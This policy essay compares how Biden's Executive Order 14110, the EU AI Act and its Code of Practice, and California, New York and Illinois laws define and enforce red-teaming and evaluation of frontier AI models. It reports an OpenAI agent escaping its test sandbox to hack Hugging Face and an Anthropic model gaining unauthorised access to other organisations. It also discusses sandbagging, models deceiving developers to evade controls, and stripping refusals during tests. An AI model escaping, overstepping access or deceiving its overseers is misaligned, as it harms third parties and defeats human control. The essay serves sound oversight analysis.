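The reporting duty was legally based on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War to help the government secure military supplies. Section 705 of the act lets the President collect information from companies to assess whether US industry can support national defence. Refusing carries a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison, according to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting*.

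The limits of Section 705 help explain why the order set no consequence for a bad test result. The section let Biden ask companies questions, but he would have needed another authority to set a pass mark or stop a company from releasing a model. Congress had not passed a law that clearly gave him that authority for AI.

Republican politicians argued that Biden was misusing the Defense Production Act by requiring AI companies to provide information under it. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, later objected that an emergency statute should not apply in peacetime to matters outside the defence industry. In *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, Bullock (2024) thought these were reasonable policy objections but weak legal ones. Congress had broadened "national defense" to cover critical infrastructure and homeland security, and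 presidents of both parties had used the act for other purposes, such as supplying California with natural gas during its 2000–2001 energy crisis.

Bullock conceded that continuous reporting was new. The government had mostly used section 705 for surveys that ended in a single assessment of an industry, including one of artificial intelligence in 1994. None of the leading AI companies that commented on the Commerce Department's later proposal objected to mandatory reporting in principle.

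The order had to specify which models it covered before anyone had tested them. Until the Commerce Department set technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order also required owners to report computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second. Running constantly at that speed, a cluster would reach the threshold for a general model in 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 1,000,000 seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

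The threshold was high for its time. In September 2024 the Commerce Department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and wrote that the model threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". The duty also covered plans, so it gave the government some warning of larger models, but it applied to few, if any, of the chatbots people were using.

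The amount of computing used to train a model is a crude measure of its danger, and ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) argued for triggers based on capabilities instead. However, developers know roughly how much computing a training run will need before it starts, but they have to test a model to find out whether it has dangerous capabilities. A capability trigger would therefore be circular, like the similar qualification in the September 2023 commitments.

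The deadlines were also badly coordinated. The Commerce Department had 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to require companies to report, but NIST had 270 days, until 26 July, to produce guidelines for the tests. NIST published draft guidance on managing the misuse of dual-use models that July, but it was still a draft when METR commented in October. Since the interim list applied only "prior to the development of guidance", it was unclear whether a draft had replaced it.

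### The first reactions

Before Biden signed the order, some researchers already thought policymakers were relying too heavily on red-teaming. Five days earlier, Friedler, Singh and colleagues (2023) had argued in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* that red-teaming works best when everyone can agree on what counts as a failure. They drew on interviews and fieldwork, including observations at DEF CON, where participants extracted the hidden credit card number more than a thousand times. Each extraction was clearly a failure of the model, but people may disagree about whether the same answer is fair.

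By that standard, section 3(d) put tasks that suit red-teaming alongside tasks that don't. Friedler and colleagues also thought red-teaming fails when people use it as a "seal of approval", or when nobody has the money or authority to fix what the testers find. The day after the signing, Brian Chen, a co-author, told Axios that the popularity of red-teaming was displacing other ways of holding AI companies to account, such as assessing a system's effects on the public (*What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety leaves out*). David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University told Axios that companies and policymakers should look at the algorithms and data behind the models instead of the models' outputs.

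Others wanted a broad definition. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, written after the DEF CON event, warned that the term was coming to mean typing clever prompts into chatbots. That would leave out attackers who steal a model or tamper with its training data, and AI systems that don't accept prompts. Google and NVIDIA had already published accounts of red-teaming that went well beyond prompts. CSET therefore wanted the term to cover both security (protection against attackers) and safety (prevention of harm from misuse or malfunction).

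A narrow definition could also stop testers from finding anything unexpected. Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli (2024) argued in *Red Teaming AI* that a red team with a rigid list of targets will mostly find faults that somebody has already thought of. DEF CON participants had made a similar complaint, because the organisers had fixed all the tasks in advance.

Geiger and Chopra welcomed some of the breadth for a more practical reason. US law gives certain protections to people who look for security flaws in good faith, but it was unclear whether these covered people who try to get a chatbot to discriminate or give harmful advice. The two were pleased that the order recognised the value of such tests, and they asked agencies to protect the people who run them. They also criticised the order for paying little attention to independent researchers.

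These are good reasons for a government to want many kinds of test, but they don't justify letting a company choose any one of them and call the result red-teaming. CSET favoured a broad definition but warned that a testing requirement without a shared meaning would be "wide open for interpretation". Fazelpour and colleagues wanted policymakers to settle who chooses the targets, who belongs to the red team, and what counts as success. Otherwise, they thought, red-teaming could become a "mere rubber stamp for industry's products".

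### The Commerce Department's survey and proposed rule

The Commerce Department began collecting information on 26 January 2024 through a mandatory survey of companies it believed were developing, or planning to develop, dual-use foundation models. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) said that developers of the most powerful systems now had to report information, "especially AI safety test results". Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the duty more broadly, telling an audience at Stanford University that companies would have to share results "every time they train a new large language model", according to *AI Tech Giants Will Have to Report Training and Safety Tests*. The order's threshold would have excluded most new large language models.

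That September, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent version in the Federal Register (2024). Any US company that planned a training run above 10²⁶ operations in the next six months would notify the bureau each quarter by email. The bureau would send back questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. If an answer was unclear, the bureau could ask for clarification within seven days.

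The proposed rule copied the order's definition of red-teaming almost word for word and kept the references to a model's "performance". But its binding text dropped the interim list and the link to NIST's guidance, so it specified even less than the order about what companies should test. The list appeared only in the bureau's explanation of why it wanted the information. METR asked the bureau to restore the list and the link.

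Elsewhere in that explanation, the bureau said it wanted test results to learn whether AI models were reliable enough for military equipment, whether hostile actors could disable or manipulate them, and whether they could help an enemy develop weapons. A tester might check reliability by running thousands of ordinary tasks and counting the errors. To check resistance to manipulation, the tester would have to attack the model, and to check for weapons capabilities, would probably switch off its refusals first. A company that had run only one of these tests could still truthfully submit its red-teaming results.

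Several organisations asked for more detail. The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) proposed that companies also report their methods, raw data and unusual results, with anonymised profiles of each tester's expertise and financial ties. Reporting only an average could hide the findings a defence official would most want to know about. In the institute's example, 100 biologists test a model and find that it improves their ability to plan a biological weapon by 10 per cent on average, but ten of them find a 20 per cent improvement.

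The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) complained that the proposal "lacks the specificity that companies need", although its example was about computing clusters. It wanted annual reports instead of quarterly ones. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked for two reports a year and changes to some definitions, while OpenAI wanted the bureau to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security.

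A defender of the proposal could answer that the vagueness mattered less than in a voluntary pledge. The bureau's list of question topics was not exhaustive, so officials could have asked for everything the Future of Life Institute wanted without changing the rule. They would also have learned over time which questions were useful. This is a strong argument for the rule, but it depends on officials knowing what to ask.

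### Ten employees under the order

A company could have met the order's red-teaming duty by having ten employees spend two days trying to make a model misbehave through a chat window. That exercise would fit section 3(d) because it is a planned effort to find faults. The order was weaker than the July 2023 commitments on who does the testing, because it did not require external evaluators.

The order was unclear about what the ten employees should test. Its definition of red-teaming referred to an AI "system", but its reporting duty referred to a "model", which it defined as one component of a larger system. The employees could therefore test a finished chatbot with all its filters on, and the company could report the outcome as the model's performance.

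The order came closest to a threat model when it mentioned biological weapons held by "non-state actors". The term excludes governments but still covers attackers with very different skills and resources. The order specifies no adversary for the other three areas on the interim list.

The company had to report what its employees found, even if they found nothing, and describe any measures it had taken in response. The order did not require it to take any measures, nor did it define what counted as a failure. A company could even have skipped the red-teaming and complied with the reporting duty by stating that it had no results.

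Unlike the commitments, the order let the government compel a company to say how many people had tested a model, for how long and with what access. An official would have learned from the answers that the red-teaming exercise was weak, but could not have used the order to delay the model's release.

### What companies reported before the order ended

On the order's first anniversary, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments in the Year* (2024) announced that companies had notified the Commerce Department of "the results of their red-team safety tests", along with their training plans and large computing clusters. It did not name the companies or describe any results. The Defense Production Act generally forbids the government from publishing information it collects from companies in this way, unless the President decides that withholding it would harm national defence.

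Companies reported some results, but it is unclear which models they came from. Seven weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had written that virtually no model in use exceeded the order's threshold. The results may have come from a very small number of models, from models not yet in use, or from smaller models that the department's survey had also covered.

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (Federal Register, 2025). He confirmed this in a letter to the House of Representatives that March, which Congress printed as *House Document 119-28* (White House, 2025). The reporting duty ended less than a year after the survey.

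Bullock had warned that a new administration might abandon the proposed rule, and it never took effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as never finalized. The government has not published the test results that companies submitted, so outsiders cannot check whether they came from months of expert work or two days of typing prompts into a chat window.

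## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to evaluate them. The Act is binding, unlike the White House commitments, and carries far larger fines than Executive Order 14110 did. But it does not define model evaluation, adversarial testing or red-teaming. Most of the detail is in a Code of Practice, which is voluntary to sign.

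### Which developers have to test

The duty to evaluate falls on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can perform many tasks competently, and other developers can build it into their products. A systemic risk, such as help with a biological attack, is one that comes specifically from the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale.

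The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. A computing cluster just large enough for the order's reporting duty, at 10²⁰ operations per second, would reach the EU threshold in 100,000 seconds, or just under 28 hours. Almost no model in use exceeded the order's threshold, but several popular ones exceeded the EU's. CSET (2025) listed GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

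The threshold may eventually cover too many models. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety rules assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold, explore measures based on capabilities, and give companies a quick way to contest the presumption.

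### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to "perform model evaluation in accordance with standardised protocols and tools" that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to identify and mitigate systemic risks.

Article 3 of the Act defines more than sixty terms, but not model evaluation or adversarial testing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the article in July 2026 to add definitions of small and mid-sized businesses, but left both testing terms undefined.

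Part of the duty is clear from its wording. A benchmark alone is not enough, because the evaluation must include an attempt to make the model fail. Under Biden's order, a benchmark could count as red-teaming if the developer ran it to look for weaknesses. The testing also has to target systemic risks, so most of the tasks at DEF CON, such as getting a chatbot to invent a mountain range, would not count.

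The article does not specify who must do the testing or how much effort they must make. According to Recital 114, providers should evaluate a model in particular before first placing it on the market, and adversarial testing may be internal or done by independent outsiders, as appropriate. Courts can use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals do not create duties of their own.

Annex XI lists what a provider must put in its technical documentation, including its evaluation results, criteria and metrics, and its method for finding the model's limitations. Where applicable, the provider must also describe its arrangements for internal or external adversarial testing. The annex gives red-teaming as an example of such testing. The Act therefore makes external testing optional, whereas companies had promised both internal and external red-teaming in the July 2023 White House commitments.

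### The missing standards

The word "standardised" causes the same difficulty here as in Biden's order, because good red-teamers adapt to what they find. The order dealt with standardised evaluation and red-teaming in separate paragraphs, whereas Article 55 makes adversarial testing part of an evaluation that must follow standardised protocols. The most sensible reading is probably that a protocol should fix things such as the testers' time, access and record-keeping, but let them choose their attacks.

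Even on that reading, somebody has to write the protocol. EU law formally provides for this through harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission requests to help companies apply a particular law. If a provider follows one, regulators presume that it complies with the parts of the law the standard covers, which is known as a "presumption of conformity". Until such a standard exists for Article 55, providers may rely on a code of practice.

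The Code still seems to fill that gap. In December 2026, Mätzler wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, expected providers to have signed the Code or to be complying with its chapters another way. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers.

Researchers have published many tests, such as the Cybench hacking challenges that METR recommended to the US Commerce Department. Some may be standardised in the loose sense that many developers use them, but wide use does not give a test official status. A public test also loses its value once most new models can solve it.

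Standards for high-risk AI systems, a separate category under the Act, are also late. European Union lawmakers postponed the main rules for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards were late, but they did not postpone Article 55.

A company would have a weak argument that it has no duty to evaluate until official protocols exist. Annex XI allows a provider to use other methods where it does not rely on public protocols. Article 55 requires a company that follows neither a code nor a harmonised standard to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Without standards, the duty still applies, and the Commission has more discretion over what satisfies it.

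### A two-day test under Article 55

A company would probably not satisfy Article 55 if its only testing were ten employees trying for two days to make its model misbehave through a chat window. The employees are doing adversarial testing in an ordinary sense, and they could document it by saving their chats. But nobody has asked them to look for systemic risks, and it would be hard to argue that their unplanned attempts follow a standardised protocol or reflect the state of the art.

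The company could improve its case with little effort by giving the employees a list of systemic risks, running public benchmarks on hacking and biology, writing everything up under the headings in Annex XI, and describing how it had mitigated any problems. The adversarial testing would still last two days and involve no outsiders, but nothing in Article 55 clearly rules that out.

Companies largely judged for themselves whether they had kept the White House commitments. Under the Act, the Commission can decide that a two-day test falls short of the state of the art, and the company would have to persuade the EU's courts otherwise. Vague wording therefore leaves room both for a company to defend a weak test and for the Commission to reject it.

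### Who signed the Code, and what signing does

The European Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025 in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety chapter concerns Article 55. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Zhipu, the Chinese developer that made the Seoul commitments, is not on the list.

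Meta had not signed the Code of Practice by the end of July 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). It must still comply with the Act and show the Commission another adequate way of doing so.

Signing the Code does not give a company a presumption of conformity, although CSET wrote that it did when the Code came out. Article 55 gives that presumption only to companies that follow harmonised standards, and a recital of the 2026 regulation confirms that codes of practice do not provide it. The same regulation removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code through an implementing act, a type of binding EU decision. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the Act's obligations and publishes its conclusion.

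Signatories get a recognised way to show compliance and probably face less scrutiny. The Commission has promised in its guidelines to trust them more, while other companies can expect more requests for information, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). A company that broke a commitment in the Code would not automatically have broken the Act, but it would have to show compliance another way.

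### Evaluation and red-teaming in the Code

The glossary in the safety chapter of the European Commission's Code defines model evaluation as "a systemic risk assessment technique" that companies can use at every stage of assessing systemic risk. Someone who didn't already know what a model evaluation was would learn little from this definition.

The chapter is much clearer about what the evaluations should cover. Companies have to examine what a model can do, what it tends to do, and what effects it has. They must also do open-ended testing to look for behaviour that nobody predicted. The chapter lists methods a company might use, including question sets, benchmarks, human uplift studies, simulations, and "red-teaming and other methods of adversarial testing". It also lists the "model organism", a model that researchers train to have a bad trait so they can study it.

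Red-teaming is only an example here, so a company could choose other methods. But the chapter separately requires companies to test whether their safeguards work "under adversarial pressure", for instance against people who try to trick a model or retrain it to remove its refusals. Companies would struggle to do this without something most AI developers would call red-teaming.

The word appears again in the rules on protecting models from theft, which require "frequent red-teaming" to check who can get into companies' networks and buildings. This is red-teaming in the security sense. The attackers that companies must defend against include outside groups roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. These groups have major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company.

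That is a real threat model, and the chapter has no equally precise description of a person misusing a chatbot to make a weapon. The drafters used "risk modelling" for the study of how harm might happen because "threat modelling" already had a specific meaning in cybersecurity. They did not take the same care with "red-teaming", which has one meaning in the rules on evaluation and another in the rules on security.

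EU lawmakers used the term "red-teaming" differently again in 2026, when they banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A recital in the regulation allows legitimate "red-teaming and evaluation activities" to check whether a system complies with the ban, where national law provides a defence. This wording separates red-teaming from evaluation, whereas the Code treats red-teaming as a kind of evaluation. The recital is still useful to testers, who might otherwise fear prosecution for trying to make a system produce illegal images.

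### What a full evaluation involves

A company that signs the safety chapter has to complete a full risk assessment before it places a model on the EU market. It must always consider four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- humans losing control of a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

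The company must also look for other systemic risks, and discrimination is one of the subjects it must consider when it does. But the inclusion of discrimination is not guaranteed, as the inclusion of bias was in the White House commitments.

Appendix 3 of the European Commission's chapter requires the results of these evaluations to be accurate in the test setting, informative about how the model behaves elsewhere, and reproducible. Suggested methods include using large enough samples, keeping test questions out of the training data, and repeating tests with stronger prompts or weaker protections.

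A red team's results are harder to reproduce than a benchmark's. But a red team can save every successful attack so that others can replay it, and a company can give the AI Office its data, code and methods. The chapter also requires open-ended testing, so a company cannot meet the standard just by repeating a fixed test.

The rules on elicitation are the strongest part. Testers must use state-of-the-art methods and reduce the risk of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. At a minimum, they must match the methods of people who might misuse the model and the way products will use it. If a company is worried about a criminal gang that can retrain a model on examples of working attacks, testing with prompts alone would fall short of the standard.

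The company then has to report how risky the model is both with its safeguards in place and when fully elicited, so the AI Office should also see what the model can do without its refusals. This addresses a weakness in Biden's order, which would have let a company report only how its model did after training it to refuse.

Appendix 3 also covers the testers' skills and working conditions. A team needs technical skill and knowledge of the risk in question. Members might show this with a doctorate, a widely used evaluation they have designed, or three years of relevant work. The team should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, to its internal workings. At least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. A team of ten would have at least 200 working days between them, compared with 20 in the two-day test.

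Independent external evaluators must also run evaluations, with adequate access, information and time. They cannot depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management. The chapter does not specify when payment becomes dependence, so it is unclear whether an evaluator that earns most of its income from one developer qualifies as independent.

After releasing a model, a company must still give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. It cannot retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. This is a considerable improvement on Biden's order, which paid little attention to independent researchers.

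### When the strict rules do not apply

While developing a model, companies can run "lighter-touch model evaluations", such as automated tests, which do not have to meet the standards in Appendix 3. Companies choose when to run them, for example after a certain amount of training, and must justify the choice in a written safety framework. A worrying result may lead to a deeper assessment.

The exemption is reasonable, because developers may test a model dozens of times during training and could hardly spend a month on each test. But a model can be dangerous before release, particularly if it has access to the company's computers. The weakest testing may therefore happen while engineers are already using the model.

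A company is also exempt from using external evaluators for a particular risk, before and after release, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially add to the risk. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm, and know of no other difference that would make it riskier.

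A model that was on the market before July 2025 can serve as the reference even if nobody has evaluated it under Appendix 3, provided the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This will rarely help with a new flagship, which is likely to beat older models on benchmarks. It helps more with a small, cheap model, or with a slightly weaker version of a flagship that has already been through the full process.

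A company can also go without external evaluators if it fails to find qualified ones. It must start looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and allow for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk. This exemption could matter a great deal because, according to Christoph, very few people are qualified to assess the most advanced models. The company must justify the lack of external evaluators to the AI Office, which could ask why a rival was able to find one.

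### What the company still decides

The table applies the five questions to Article 55 and to the full assessment in the Code.

| Question | Article 55 | Full assessment under the Code | Left to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is tested? | The model | Model versions that create the risk, including the most advanced and those with few or no safeguards | Which versions are close enough to test together |
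| Against which threat? | Systemic risks | Four named risks and any others the company identifies | The scenarios, including who the attacker is |
| By whom, and with what access? | Not specified | A qualified internal team and usually independent outsiders, with adequate access and time | Which outsiders, how many, and what is "adequate" |
| What counts as failure? | Not specified | A risk that is unacceptable under criteria written in advance | The criteria |
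| What follows from a failure? | The provider must mitigate the risk | The company must not proceed until the risk is acceptable | Which measures to take, and whether they are enough |

The Code describes how to run a test more precisely than any of the earlier texts, but it is much less precise about what result is too dangerous. For each of the four named risks, a company must define measurable levels based on the model's capabilities, including at least one level that the model has not reached. One company might treat a model as too dangerous if it helped a biology student complete a difficult step in making a pathogen, while another might do so only if the model could guide the student through the whole process. Both could follow the Code if they justified their choice and left a safety margin for mistakes such as poor elicitation.

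Companies can still adjust their tolerance for risk just before a release, although CSET thought that writing the criteria in advance would at least prevent this. A company can update its safety framework, and the final version only has to be ready two weeks before the model goes on the market. But the company has to record how and why the framework changed, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

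The phrase "state of the art" is also open to interpretation. The glossary defines it as going beyond best practice, and defines best practice as the methods that providers of these models accept as best. The minimum standard would therefore be low if all the leading companies tested badly, but if one of them tested well, the AI Office could use its methods to argue that the others should do better.

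The AI Office does not approve models before release. A company must submit its report by the time the model goes on the market, though it can sometimes send the full version up to 15 business days later. The public may see only a summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. CSET criticised this because it leaves outsiders with little to examine. The AI Office receives at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so its officials can compare them with the company's claims, which a journalist probably cannot do.

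### The two-day test under the Code

The two-day test would clearly break the Code if a company used it as its main evaluation before releasing a new flagship model. The employees have too little time, only ordinary chat access, and no method for drawing out the model's full abilities. No outsiders take part, and nobody has decided in advance what would be unacceptable. The company also could not ignore a serious finding, because it has promised not to proceed while a risk is unacceptable.

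The same test would be allowed during development, as one of the lighter-touch evaluations. This is sensible, because ten employees with a chat window may find an obvious problem months before a specialist team starts work.

A company that wanted to do as little as possible could still write scenarios with unskilled attackers, set a high tolerance for risk, and advertise for outside evaluators in a month when few were available. But its own staff would need about 20 business days and a version of the model with few safeguards, and they would have to use state-of-the-art elicitation even if the attackers in the scenarios were unskilled. The test would be biased but still far better than the two-day exercise, and the AI Office would receive the paperwork needed to challenge it.

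### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties in Article 55 began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm WSGR's alert *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3 per cent at more than €9 billion.

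The AI Office can also demand a company's documents and, if they are not enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The company has to provide access, which may include source code. In serious cases, the office can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. If a company has run a weak test, the office can run a better one, whereas an official under Biden's order could only ask more questions.

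It is doubtful that the office has enough staff to do this often. A Commission official told Soares that it had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 in its AI safety team. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had wanted 100 in that team. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the office, subject to the 2027 budget. The 2026 regulation requires the EU to give the office adequate resources, also subject to the budget.

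That regulation also gave the office sole responsibility for most AI systems whose provider developed the underlying model, so it oversees both an OpenAI model and the chatbot OpenAI builds on it. This could help with the first of the five questions, since a model may be dangerous on its own but fairly safe behind a product's filters. The office can order companies to give it access to these systems and can inspect their premises.

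The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The office also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

That summer, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. The AI Office sent both companies requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the requests covered security, "external evaluation" and how companies monitor the use of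 their models.

Good elicitation often means giving a model tools and removing its refusals, which makes an escape during testing more harmful, as the OpenAI case shows. Article 55 barely addresses this danger, but the Code requires companies to isolate models in sandboxes (closed computing environments) to reduce the risk that a model will copy itself out. A company that follows the Code's rules on elicitation therefore needs to follow its security rules just as carefully.

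It is unclear whether the Act covers the lab incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of models that escape during testing, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that lawyers disagreed about the Act's reach. The companies could point to Article 3, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Commission could answer that Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's "development". The exclusion would help the companies little if the models involved were already on the market.

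The Code is clearer on this point. Its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, recognised that they should assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. They also agreed to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. But the Code is voluntary, and the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act.

The Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies on 6 December 2026, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg had reported that formal investigations could begin that month.

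## US state laws and federal testing agreements, 2025 and 2026

When Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, AI developers no longer had to report their test results to the federal government. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws covering the largest developers. In June 2026 Trump signed an order inviting companies to let the government measure how well their models can hack.

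None of these four texts contains the word "red-teaming". The state laws refer to assessments, third-party evaluators and, in Illinois, audits, while the federal order refers to benchmarking. The drafters defined none of these terms, so dropping "red-teaming" did not settle what companies have to do.

### What the state laws mean by testing

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful AI models, and convened a working group to propose an alternative. The result was SB 53, which he signed on 29 September 2025. An analysis for the California Assembly called it much narrower than the vetoed bill and a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

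The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same number used in Biden's order. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenues above $500 million.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" for managing catastrophic risks. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could be catastrophic and how it uses third parties to assess the risks. When the company releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

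A month-long uplift trial would be an assessment under this law, but arguably so would a memo in which an employee argues from a model's benchmark scores that it is probably safe. Red-teaming, even in its broad sense, requires someone to try out the model, which an assessment may not.

The California Legislature defined "catastrophic risk" much more tightly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

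- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The law therefore doesn't cover bias. It apparently also doesn't cover a criminal gang's use of a model to break into a hospital's network if the gang supervises every step, although help with hacking is one of the first things a red team would look for. The definition also excludes information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form. Getting a model to repeat a chemistry textbook, for example, doesn't count as finding a catastrophic risk, so a good assessment has to compare the model's output with what is already public.

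The word "evaluation" matters most in the incident-reporting rule. If a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, and this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, the developer must report it unless the deception happened in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The exemption makes sense because testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose.

But the exemption probably would not cover the OpenAI agent that escaped and hacked Hugging Face, since OpenAI was testing the agent's hacking skills and had not set out to make it deceive the company. OpenAI still might not have had to report the escape under this rule. If nobody was hurt and the damage stayed below $1 billion, the duty to report would depend on whether the agent had deceived OpenAI rather than simply escaped.

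Earlier drafts of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act required a third-party audit, but the final version dropped that requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Legislators then amended the act to bring it closer to California's law and delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

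Much of the amendment follows SB 53 word for word. The New York State Assembly's version, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the ten subjects, whereas California requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. The bill also puts a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services in charge and lets that office write further rules on reporting and publication.

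Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law repeats most of California's text and adds an annual independent audit. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin in January 2028.

### Publishing a plan and running a set test

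A law could, for example, require ten outside biologists to spend 20 working days trying to get weapons advice from a version of the model that does not refuse requests, and forbid the model's release if any of them obtained a complete method. A regulator could check how many biologists took part, how long they worked, which version they used and what they got.

The three states instead require each company to write its own plan and follow it. The regulator mainly has to decide whether the company followed its plan, and that decision depends on how precisely the plan is worded.

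A cautious lawyer would advise a company to promise as little as possible in its framework, because vague promises are harder to enforce. Suppose one company promises that 20 outside experts will test each new model for four weeks, and then uses only 15. It has broken its framework and could be fined. If a rival promises "appropriate expert testing" and uses ten of its own employees for two days, its test is far worse, but a prosecutor would struggle to show that it had broken its promise.

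Other pressures work against this. Customers and journalists can read the frameworks, and most of the leading developers have signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires a much more detailed framework. The words "in detail" in New York's law also give officials a reason to reject a framework of a few general phrases.

A company can also change its plan, but in all three states it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It could apparently lower its standards and release a model before publishing the revised plan, although its report on the model would have to be ready by the release.

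The state laws are stronger than the 2023 pledges, which carried no penalty. In California, a company that breaks its own published framework can now be liable for up to $1 million.

### What a state could enforce

| | California | New York, as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten subjects | Describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" them | Same wording as California |
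| Outside testers | The developer describes how it approaches using them and reports how far they were involved | Same | Same |
| Independent check on the company | None | None | Annual audit from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who enforces the testing rules | The attorney general | The attorney general, with a new office that can write rules | The attorney general |
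| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

In each state, the attorney general can sue a large developer for failing to publish a compliant document, making a misleading statement, failing to report an incident, or not following its own framework. The Illinois attorney general can also sue a large developer for failing to have the audit done.

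A dangerous test result is not among the grounds. If testers found that a model gave expert help with nerve agents, the company could publish that finding and still release the model, provided its framework allowed it. The framework must describe how the company reviews such findings when deciding whether to release a model, but the company chooses which findings would prevent a release.

The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, whereas the EU can fine a provider 3 per cent. None of the three laws lets officials test a model themselves, which the EU's AI Office can do.

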